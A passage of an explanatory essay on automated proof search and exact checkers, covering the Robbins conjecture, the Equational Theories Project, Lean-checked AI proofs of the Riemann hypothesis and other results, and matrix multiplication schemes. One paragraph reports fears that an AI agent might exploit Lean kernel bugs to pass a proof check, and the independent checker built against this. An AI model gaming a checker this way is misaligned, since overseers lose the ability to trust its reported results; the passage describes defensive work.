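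The new version passed the whole suite on all six platforms before Sumner merged it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used it since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in an ordinary installed copy. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. It had also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

Those 19 faults are false acceptances, since the code containing them had passed over a million checks. Several came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One line checked a condition and also updated a list that Bun uses to reload web pages. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so that version no longer updated the list. Another fault came from a placeholder number that an agent left in the code. It cut the number of long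 file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

The 11 days don't include the years that Bun's developers had spent building the old program and its tests. The task also suited this kind of checker unusually well, because in a port the old program already defines the right behaviour almost everywhere. A program that needs repair is wrong on exactly the inputs that matter, so someone has to supply the right answer. Qi and colleagues remark that the easiest way to get that answer may often be to fix the bug by hand first.

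## The Robbins conjecture and the equational theories project

A program can search for proofs without being given the right answer, because a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. This works even for a theorem nobody has proved before. In October 1996, such a program settled an algebra question that had been open for over sixty years.

### Three equations for Boolean algebra

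Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Its usual definition has about ten laws, but in 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three are enough. Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". The first two laws are familiar from ordinary addition: x + y = y + x, and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

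n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's equation, as one can confirm by trying "true" and "false" for x and y. The open question was whether every structure that satisfies the three equations is a Boolean algebra. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof. The logician Alfred Tarski later worked on the problem, and *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) reports that he gave it to graduate students and visiting mathematicians.

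### Winker's easier target

Steve Winker learned of the problem in 1979. Larry Wos, of Argonne National Laboratory, suggested looking for extra assumptions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. Argonne's theorem provers easily showed that some assumptions were enough, such as n(n(x)) = x for every x. Winker then used insight from the provers' searches to prove by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains even one pair of elements, C and D, for which n(C + D) = n(C), a much weaker assumption.

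Winker's proof made the search much easier to finish. Instead of having to derive Huntington's equation specifically, a program could settle the question by deriving any equation of the form n(s + t) = n(s), whatever expressions s and t were. Winker did this work in the early 1980s, and McCune reports no significant mathematical progress between then and 1996.

### How EQP found the proof

William McCune, also at Argonne, wrote EQP, a prover that works only with equations. McCune wanted to prove that n(x + y) = n(x) for some x and y. EQP started from the assumption that no x and y satisfy this, and derived consequences of Robbins's equation until one contradicted the assumption.

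The basic step is to substitute expressions for the variables so that part of one equation matches a side of another, and then to replace equals with equals. For example, put n(a + b) for x and n(a) + b for y in Robbins's equation. The part n(x + n(y)) becomes n(n(a + b) + n(n(a) + b)), which equals b by Robbins's equation itself. The result is a new equation:

n(n(n(a + b) + n(a) + b) + b) = n(a + b)

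This equation can be combined with itself and with the original, as can every equation derived from it, so the number of equations grows very quickly. Hurd describes how EQP limited this growth. The program used equations with a shorter side to simplify others. It avoided rewriting inside an expression that a substitution had just introduced, since it could have done that rewriting earlier. It also treated a + b and b + a as the same expression, so it didn't have to derive every equation in every order, but matching took more computation. For instance, there are 1,044,569 ways to match x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which a further rule cut to 139. McCune also had EQP discard any equation with a weight above 70, where weight is roughly the number of symbols.

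The matching rule and the weight limit could have made EQP miss a proof, but only a bug could have made it accept a wrong one, because every equation it kept followed from Robbins's. To guard against a bug, McCune used EQP's proof to guide a second prover, Otter, to a more detailed one. A very simple program then checked every step.

The successful run took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. Beeson reports in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the proof was only fifteen lines long and that nobody noticed the run had succeeded until a day later. Eight days understates the effort, though. McCune made many runs, studying the output and adjusting the settings each time, and explained that it wasn't a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button" (quoted in Marciszewski, *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, 1997). The figure also leaves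 out Winker's work and the years Argonne had spent developing provers.

In a later search, reported in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, EQP derived Huntington's equation directly, without Winker's reduction. But the first success relied on the easier target that the reduction provided, and McCune learned from it that the conjecture was true and that this kind of search could reach a proof.

### Why few similar results followed

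The Robbins conjecture is a clear case of search succeeding where experts had failed. Some people wondered whether mathematicians had given the problem their best effort. Beeson replies that Tarski had studied it and that none of the critics could find a proof either. As of 2000, every known proof was based on EQP's, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*.

The computer proof of the Robbins conjecture did not change how most mathematicians worked. Beeson, writing after 2002, put the number of theorems first proved by a computer at under 100. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* notes that some of the theorems computers proved before Robbins were also hard. The same page lists a few theoretical applications of the Robbins theorem and no known practical ones.

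The most likely reason is that very little mathematics looks like the Robbins problem, which can be stated in three short equations with no further definitions. EQP could not express most theorems. The usual axioms for whole numbers, for example, include a principle of induction that refers to sets of numbers as well as individual numbers. EQP also could not invent concepts or pick out intermediate statements worth proving separately. Mathematicians do both to break long proofs into manageable parts, and Winker had done this for EQP on the Robbins problem.

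Even purely equational problems get much harder as the equations get longer. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) looked for single laws that define a group in terms of division. Each candidate used division eight times. With Prover9, a successor to Otter, some of the proofs took 20 times as long as proving all 8,178,279 true implications between laws with at most four operations. It helped to first prove a simple property and then add it to the assumptions, as Winker had done. For 13 candidates, the team found neither a proof nor a counterexample, despite runs of up to ten hours each.

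### Twenty-two million questions

Those shorter laws were the project's main subject. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, launched it in September 2024, and more than fifty people contributed. They considered a single operation, written ◇, and assumed nothing about it. There are 4,694 different laws that use it at most four times, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. For each ordered pair of laws, the contributors tried to determine whether every operation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. They had answered all 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions by 14 April 2025.

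Showing that one law implies another takes a proof, while showing that it doesn't takes a counterexample, which for a small set is a multiplication table. For example, let x ◇ y be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 if either is 0. The order of x and y makes no difference, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law. The same table also rules out many other implications.

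The counts below include the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself.

| Type of implication | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a counterexample of at most four elements | 13,632,566 | 61.9% |
| True | 8,178,279 | 37.1% |
| False, with only larger or infinite counterexamples | 222,791 | 1.0% |

Trying all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements took 165 processor-hours, and 524 of the tables were enough to settle every implication in the first row. Bolan and colleagues report that these make up 96.3% of the false implications, but their own counts give 98.4%.

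Simple methods also settled about half of the true implications. Using one law to rewrite another proved about 15,000 of them directly, and chaining these together (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) gave about four million more. Automated provers could handle all the true ones. With its default settings, Prover9 took at most a second per law to prove everything the law implies, except for four laws that took somewhat longer. So nobody had to find an easier target for the prover, as Winker had done for EQP.

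### What the last one per cent needed

There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, too many to try, and random ones satisfied few laws, so people had to decide which larger tables to test. One productive choice was to number the elements from 0 to p − 1 and let x ◇ y be the remainder when ax + by is divided by p. With eleven elements there are 11¹²¹ possible tables but only 121 of this form. One of them, x + 7y, shows that the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ x.

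People also sped up searches by working out what a counterexample would have to look like. The program Mace4 could not rule out all eleven-element tables in seven hours, but it finished in under five minutes once someone specified that certain rows could not repeat an entry. Adding a simpler law, known to follow from the first law, cut the time to under a second. Not every true fact helped, and one slowed the search. The smallest counterexample has 15 elements. Before the contributors knew how to search for it, they had used theory to construct one with 232 elements.

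For some false implications, no search of finite tables could ever succeed. Consider these two laws:

- x = (x ◇ y) ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ y)
- x = (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ y

Any finite table that satisfies one also satisfies the other, but an infinite table can satisfy the first law and not the second. One such table uses the integers, with x ◇ y defined as x moved one step away from y, or x itself if the two are equal. This operation always satisfies the first law. With x = 0 and y = 1, x ◇ y is −1, then −1 ◇ 1 is −2, and −1 ◇ −2 is 0, as required. The second law fails for the same numbers because 0 ◇ 1 is −1, then 0 ◇ −1 is 1, and 1 ◇ 1 is 1 instead of 0. At least 820 implications hold for every finite table but fail for some infinite one.

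Contributors often built infinite counterexamples by filling in a table one entry at a time, following rules meant to ensure that they could always add another entry without breaking the law. Provers could find some of these rules, but others needed a human guess, which the contributors never managed to automate. They could still use provers to test a guess. A new rule was useless if it and the law together implied the statement they wanted to refute, and it was probably safe if a prover failed to show this after a long run. People were also bad at checking that a set of rules worked, because the arguments had many special cases. Provers and Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, often exposed gaps in these arguments.

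About two dozen false implications needed their own delicate constructions. On 10 November 2024, less than two months after the launch, Tao (2024), in *713, 1289, 1447*, counted two unresolved implications, treating mirror images as the same. Another 61 had informal proofs that nobody had yet put into Lean. Finishing took five more months. The hardest task was to show that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). Contributors combined several methods. They first decided how elements of the form x ◇ x should behave, then extended the operation table around them in stages. The Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

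Language models helped mainly with writing code, and on most of the hard cases they produced no useful ideas that people hadn't already had. Most of the work was done in 2024, before much stronger models appeared. In *Employing the newest AI tools*, Brox (2025) quotes Tao's view that these stronger models could have resolved many of the implications, but that the older provers did most of the same work far more cheaply.

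### Exact checking and wrong questions

Lean let the project accept work from strangers without checking their arguments by hand. It directly checked 10,657 proofs of true implications and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the other answers from these. An approximate checker would have been much less useful. Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicted 99.7% of the answers correctly, which leaves about 66,000 errors, far more than the number of hard cases.

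Exact checking did not catch errors in how contributors stated a problem. Prover9 has its own convention for where "for all" applies in a formula, and contributors sometimes overlooked it and gave the program a different statement from the one they meant. The resulting false proofs concerned an implication that was still open in December 2025, after the team had extended the project to finite tables. The open question is whether every finite table that satisfies x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) also satisfies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

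The team suspects that the answer is no, and an infinite counterexample is already known. One contributor to the discussion Brox started expected that a finite counterexample would fit on a sheet of paper and be easy to verify. He and a few others had tried and failed to settle the question with Aristotle, an AI prover.

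## Computer-checked proofs written by AI models

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, and so do the AI systems that settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026. Unlike EQP, Lean can express theorems from almost any area of mathematics.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and it applies the same rules to proofs written by people and by machines. Unless the kernel has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof.

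Lean's kernel does not check whether a formal statement matches the theorem people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. At worst, someone wastes time trying to prove this version. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

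An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through. That is reasonable here, because a list with a wrong or missing group would probably have made the theorem false.

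A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something other than its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a related finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean proof and the written proof were different arguments, so checking one did not show whether the other was correct.

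### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean's verdicts to train its generator. The company tested it on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and published the method in *Nature* in 2025. It works like this:

1. A language model translates about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, with many versions of each, which gives about 80 million formal statements.
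2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. Lean lists what remains to be proved, a neural network suggests the next line and estimates how much work would be left, and a tree search explores the most promising lines.
3. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on it. The improved network then tries again, and statements that were too hard before come within reach.
4. For a hard problem that still resists, a language model writes a very large number of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof repeats the training loop on these variants and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

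Mistranslated problems do little harm in training, because each is still a definite statement that is worth learning to prove or disprove. In the contest, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the questions by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest, but failed on both combinatorics problems. Each proof took it between a few minutes and three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored one point short of a gold medal, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

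This is fully automated search. The last step automates finding easier questions, which Steve Winker did by hand for the Robbins problem. It also avoids a weakness of GenProg's scoring. Lean gives no partial credit for half a proof, but a solved variant is a complete success, and the network can learn from it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of 2026 came from a general-purpose model working with a mathematician. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line in the complex plane, called the critical line. These zeros determine the error in a standard formula that estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that this error grows only slightly faster than √x.

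On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It also covers a generalisation about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

The starting point was an older proof of a similar statement about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's version of that proof counts points by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. Suppose the function can have at most D zeros, where a repeated zero counts as many times as it repeats, so the triple zero of (x − 1)³ at 1 counts as three. If the function has an m-fold zero at every point, there are at most D/m points, so a large m gives a tight bound. But repeated zeros are defined through derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

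Alpöge knew a simpler setting in which other ideas could replace repeated zeros, and steered the search towards a similar one. There he and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √X of them to handle a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand in a row when X is a million. Alpöge had little command of the theory needed from that point on. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts on 6 October, although the two had worked on related mathematics for months.

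According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the one very hard part of the finished argument is proving a one-sided bound on a weighted sum over primes, on intervals from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. A zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound, so there are none, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

### How others checked it

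Alpöge published only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

1. **Is the statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Claude had no part in wording the theorem.
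2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors. This takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his own machine ran out of memory.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

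The extra checkers guard against bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof too.

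A human attempt at a proof, released the same day, shows how much this kind of checking helps. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page document that another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had found problems in it.

### Verified but not understood

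Claude also wrote out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ordinary language, but the result was unreadable. Alpöge found that its first theorem opened by explaining that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. The text is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

Alpöge's own four-page outline did not help experts much either. One expert told Quanta that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this result last of three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them.

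*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI systems in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that it does not yet prove. Shortening the proof went much faster than explaining it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. The shorter proof passed every check the next day. An exact checker makes such rewriting safe, because any shortcut that breaks the proof fails to compile. But the checker does not measure clarity, so the same method cannot be relied on to produce an explanation.

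Mathematicians can now use the theorem, which many earlier results depend on, but those who hoped to learn new methods from a proof have to wait until somebody can explain this one.

### VP ≠ VNP and the Jacobian conjecture

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out for a 20 × 20 table, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gets the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

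Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own proof, with about 440,000 lines, less than four hours later. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody in the previous forty-plus years had proved that computing the permanent of an m × m matrix takes more than roughly m² log m steps. 张 (2026) writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

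The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July 2026 by a counterexample, which is much easier to check than a proof. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In one dimension this is obvious, because a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions for which the conjecture fails. The same map disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves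 unchanged.

Checking such an example requires only computing the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point. In a July post on the counterexample, Tao called it extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Lander and Parkin's approach would therefore probably have failed here, even with an equally good checker.

### Did automated search solve these problems?

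Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so they count as direct solving. But the model's ability came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes huge numbers of attempts at problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is an automated search over ways of reasoning, which the developers ran before anyone posed the problem. AlphaProof combines direct solving with automated search, since it also trains on the problem at hand.

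What is known about the effort behind each result varies a great deal:

| Result | Computing | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's olympiad proofs (2024) | minutes to three days each | translating the problems into Lean |
| Erdős problem 1196 (early 2026) | about 80 minutes | one person using ChatGPT and Lean |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | millions of dollars | an approach that mathematicians had developed |
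| Most of OpenAI's October results | not known | a single prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | not known | months of expert guidance |

The figure for the Erdős problem, which had been open for 60 years, comes from the Simons Foundation. The Navier–Stokes figure comes from TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Navier–Stokes looks most like a conventional search, with many AI agents working at once, but people had narrowed the search beforehand. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argued that OpenAI chose the problem because mathematicians were already close, and that a search with a checker can succeed once someone knows which path to explore.

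People disagree about how much Alpöge mattered. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An August headline on the site that published 张's article gives this some support, since it reported that Anthropic had tried and failed to solve the hypothesis. But one failure three months earlier is weak evidence of what a newer model could do, and the VP ≠ VNP proof shows that Claude can now settle a problem of this age without an outside expert guiding it for months. The fairest test would be to give several models the same problem with and without a guide, and nobody appears to have done that for a problem this hard.

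Lists of solved problems also leave out the unsolved ones. Wang and colleagues assembled 113 problems, most of them open, whose answers a program can check quickly. Most of the leading models they tested solved fewer than 10%, though two of the models together produced six new results. The newest models would probably do better, but a fast, exact checker was not enough to make most of these problems easy.

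A team with a precisely stated problem should therefore try a strong general model before building a search system, since an attempt may take only an hour or two of computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". The mathematical results support this prediction for problems where the test is nearly perfect, but they are much weaker evidence when people have to judge the answer.

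### Proofs about software

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a tool for proving that programs are correct, and AI models have now made such proofs much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes found bugs that it had to fix before the property held.

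Anthropic compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the seL4 team proved that its program does what a detailed specification requires, which is much harder than proving that certain faults are absent. One new result concerns a library for RISC-V, a family of processors. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs or programs that use the library in other ways.

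Within those limits, the proof covers every possible input, which no test suite can do. It would have ruled out the kind of security hole that GenProg reopened in libtiff, if an input within the size limit could trigger it. But someone still has to choose which property to prove. The Rust version of Bun had a bug that stopped it from updating its list for reloading web pages. The bug caused no memory error, so a proof of memory safety would not have caught it.

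## Faster matrix multiplication found by search

Choosing the right property to check is much easier for matrix multiplication than for most software. A method is correct if it gives the right product for every pair of matrices, and a computer can check this in a fraction of a second. Graphics programs and neural networks multiply matrices constantly, so people have spent over fifty years looking for faster methods.

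### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Take one 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, and another with rows e, f and g, h. Each entry of their product combines a row of the first with a column of the second:

- top left: ae + bg
- top right: af + bh
- bottom left: ce + dg
- bottom right: cf + dh

This takes eight multiplications. For two n × n matrices the same method takes n³, as Pietraho (2022) explains in *Fast matrix multiplication*. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven:

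- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four entries, in the same order as before, are P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇, P₃ + P₅, P₂ + P₄ and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. Expanding the brackets confirms this. For example, the top right entry is P₃ + P₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it doesn't help with a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices. But the letters in its formulas can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying large blocks takes far more computation than adding them. The formulas work for blocks because they never swap the order of two factors, and AB and BA usually differ when A and B are matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, applying the method to four blocks and then again within each block product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead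 of 64. Each doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven instead of eight, so the count for n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.81. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices this way takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

### Turning the problem into a table

To search for such schemes, researchers describe the problem as a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, of which eight contain 1 and the rest contain 0. Cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the product of the i-th entry of the first matrix and the j-th entry of the second is one of the terms added to get the k-th entry of the answer.

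Three short lists describe each multiplication in a scheme. For P₅ = (a + b)h, the list 1, 1, 0, 0 picks out a + b and the list 0, 0, 0, 1 picks out h. The list −1, 1, 0, 0 means that the scheme subtracts P₅ from the top left entry and adds it to the top right. Each multiplication has its own table, where each cell is the product of one number from each list. A scheme is correct exactly when its tables add up to the target table. The smallest number of these tables that can add up to the target is the target's rank. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) uses this rank to define the complexity of matrix multiplication.

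For 4 × 4 matrices the table has 4,096 cells, and checking a scheme of 48 multiplications against all of them takes under 400,000 simple operations. Because the checker tests every cell, it never accepts a wrong scheme. Outsiders can also check a published scheme. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one user reports confirming a scheme from AlphaEvolve with an ordinary algebra program that expanded all the formulas.

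Finding a scheme is much harder. Even in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, the three lists for one multiplication in a 4 × 4 scheme can be filled in 2⁴⁸ ways, or about 280 trillion. A complete scheme needs nearly fifty multiplications.

### AlphaTensor

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system for this search, AlphaTensor, in *Nature*, in 2022. Like AlphaDev, which followed a year later, it turned the problem into a single-player game and adapted AlphaZero to play it:

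1. The game starts with the target table.
2. Each move chooses three lists of numbers and subtracts the corresponding piece from the table.
3. Every move costs one point. The game ends when all the cells are zero, or at a move limit, with an extra penalty for what remains.
4. As in AlphaDev, a neural network guides a tree search, and the network trains on the results.

The researchers also trained the network on artificial puzzles. They made each one by adding up random pieces, so they knew a solution in advance.

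In arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best earlier method used 49. It also lowered the count for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96. These schemes rely on 1 + 1 being 0, so they don't work for ordinary numbers. When the researchers instead rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed on particular chips, it found methods that multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the commonly used ones on the same hardware.

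### A random walk among correct schemes

Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a scheme for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications. They started from DeepMind's scheme and transformed it until they could remove one multiplication. They described a general version of the method two months later in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022).

If a scheme contains two products with a common factor, xy and xz, one can replace xy with x(y + z). Wherever the scheme used xy, it now uses x(y + z) − xz, and it already computes xz. This change, called a flip, leaves the answer and the number of multiplications the same. After many random flips, two products such as xy and xz may contribute to the same entries in the same proportions. The single product x(y + z) can then replace both, which saves a multiplication.

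A walk that starts from a correct scheme can only reach other correct schemes, so the search doesn't have to reject wrong ones. It also needs no neural network. Kauers and Moosbauer used it to lower the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices of ordinary numbers from 98 to 97. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to symmetric schemes, which makes the search space much smaller, and reached 93. They also lowered the count for 6 × 6 matrices from 160 to 153. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, then used these two schemes as starting points to lower the counts for several rectangular sizes.

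As with AlphaDev's sorting routines, a search that exploited the structure of the problem could compete with the learned system while using much less computation, though its first improvement built on AlphaTensor's result. Neither method made progress on 3 × 3 matrices, for which the best known scheme has used 23 multiplications since 1976. An earlier search by Marijn Heule, Kauers and Martina Seidl found more than 17,000 different schemes with 23 multiplications, but none with 22.

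### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve used a language model to rewrite an optimisation program that searched for such schemes, whereas AlphaTensor searched for them directly. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all, but for 5 × 5 it only matched Moosbauer and Poole's 93.

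DeepMind claimed an improvement only on the best method known "in this setting", as *Strassen, minus one* notes, and the setting matters. AlphaTensor had already reached 47 modulo 2. Shmuel Winograd had reached 48 in 1968, under a different assumption, with this identity:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every column. Likewise, y₁y₂ depends only on a column of the second matrix and can be reused for every row. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman cut the number to 46 in 1970. But the identity requires y₂x₂ to equal x₂y₂, which holds for numbers but not for blocks of a matrix, so these schemes can't be applied to larger matrices block by block as Strassen's can. People still study them, for instance in *Exploring Commutative Matrix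 Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025).

The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic gave a scheme that works in any arithmetic where one can divide by two. They also found a change of coordinates that converts AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix from complex numbers to ordinary fractions. Later work, such as *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), keeps the 48 multiplications and reduces rounding errors, which the number of multiplications doesn't measure.

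| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before | After | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
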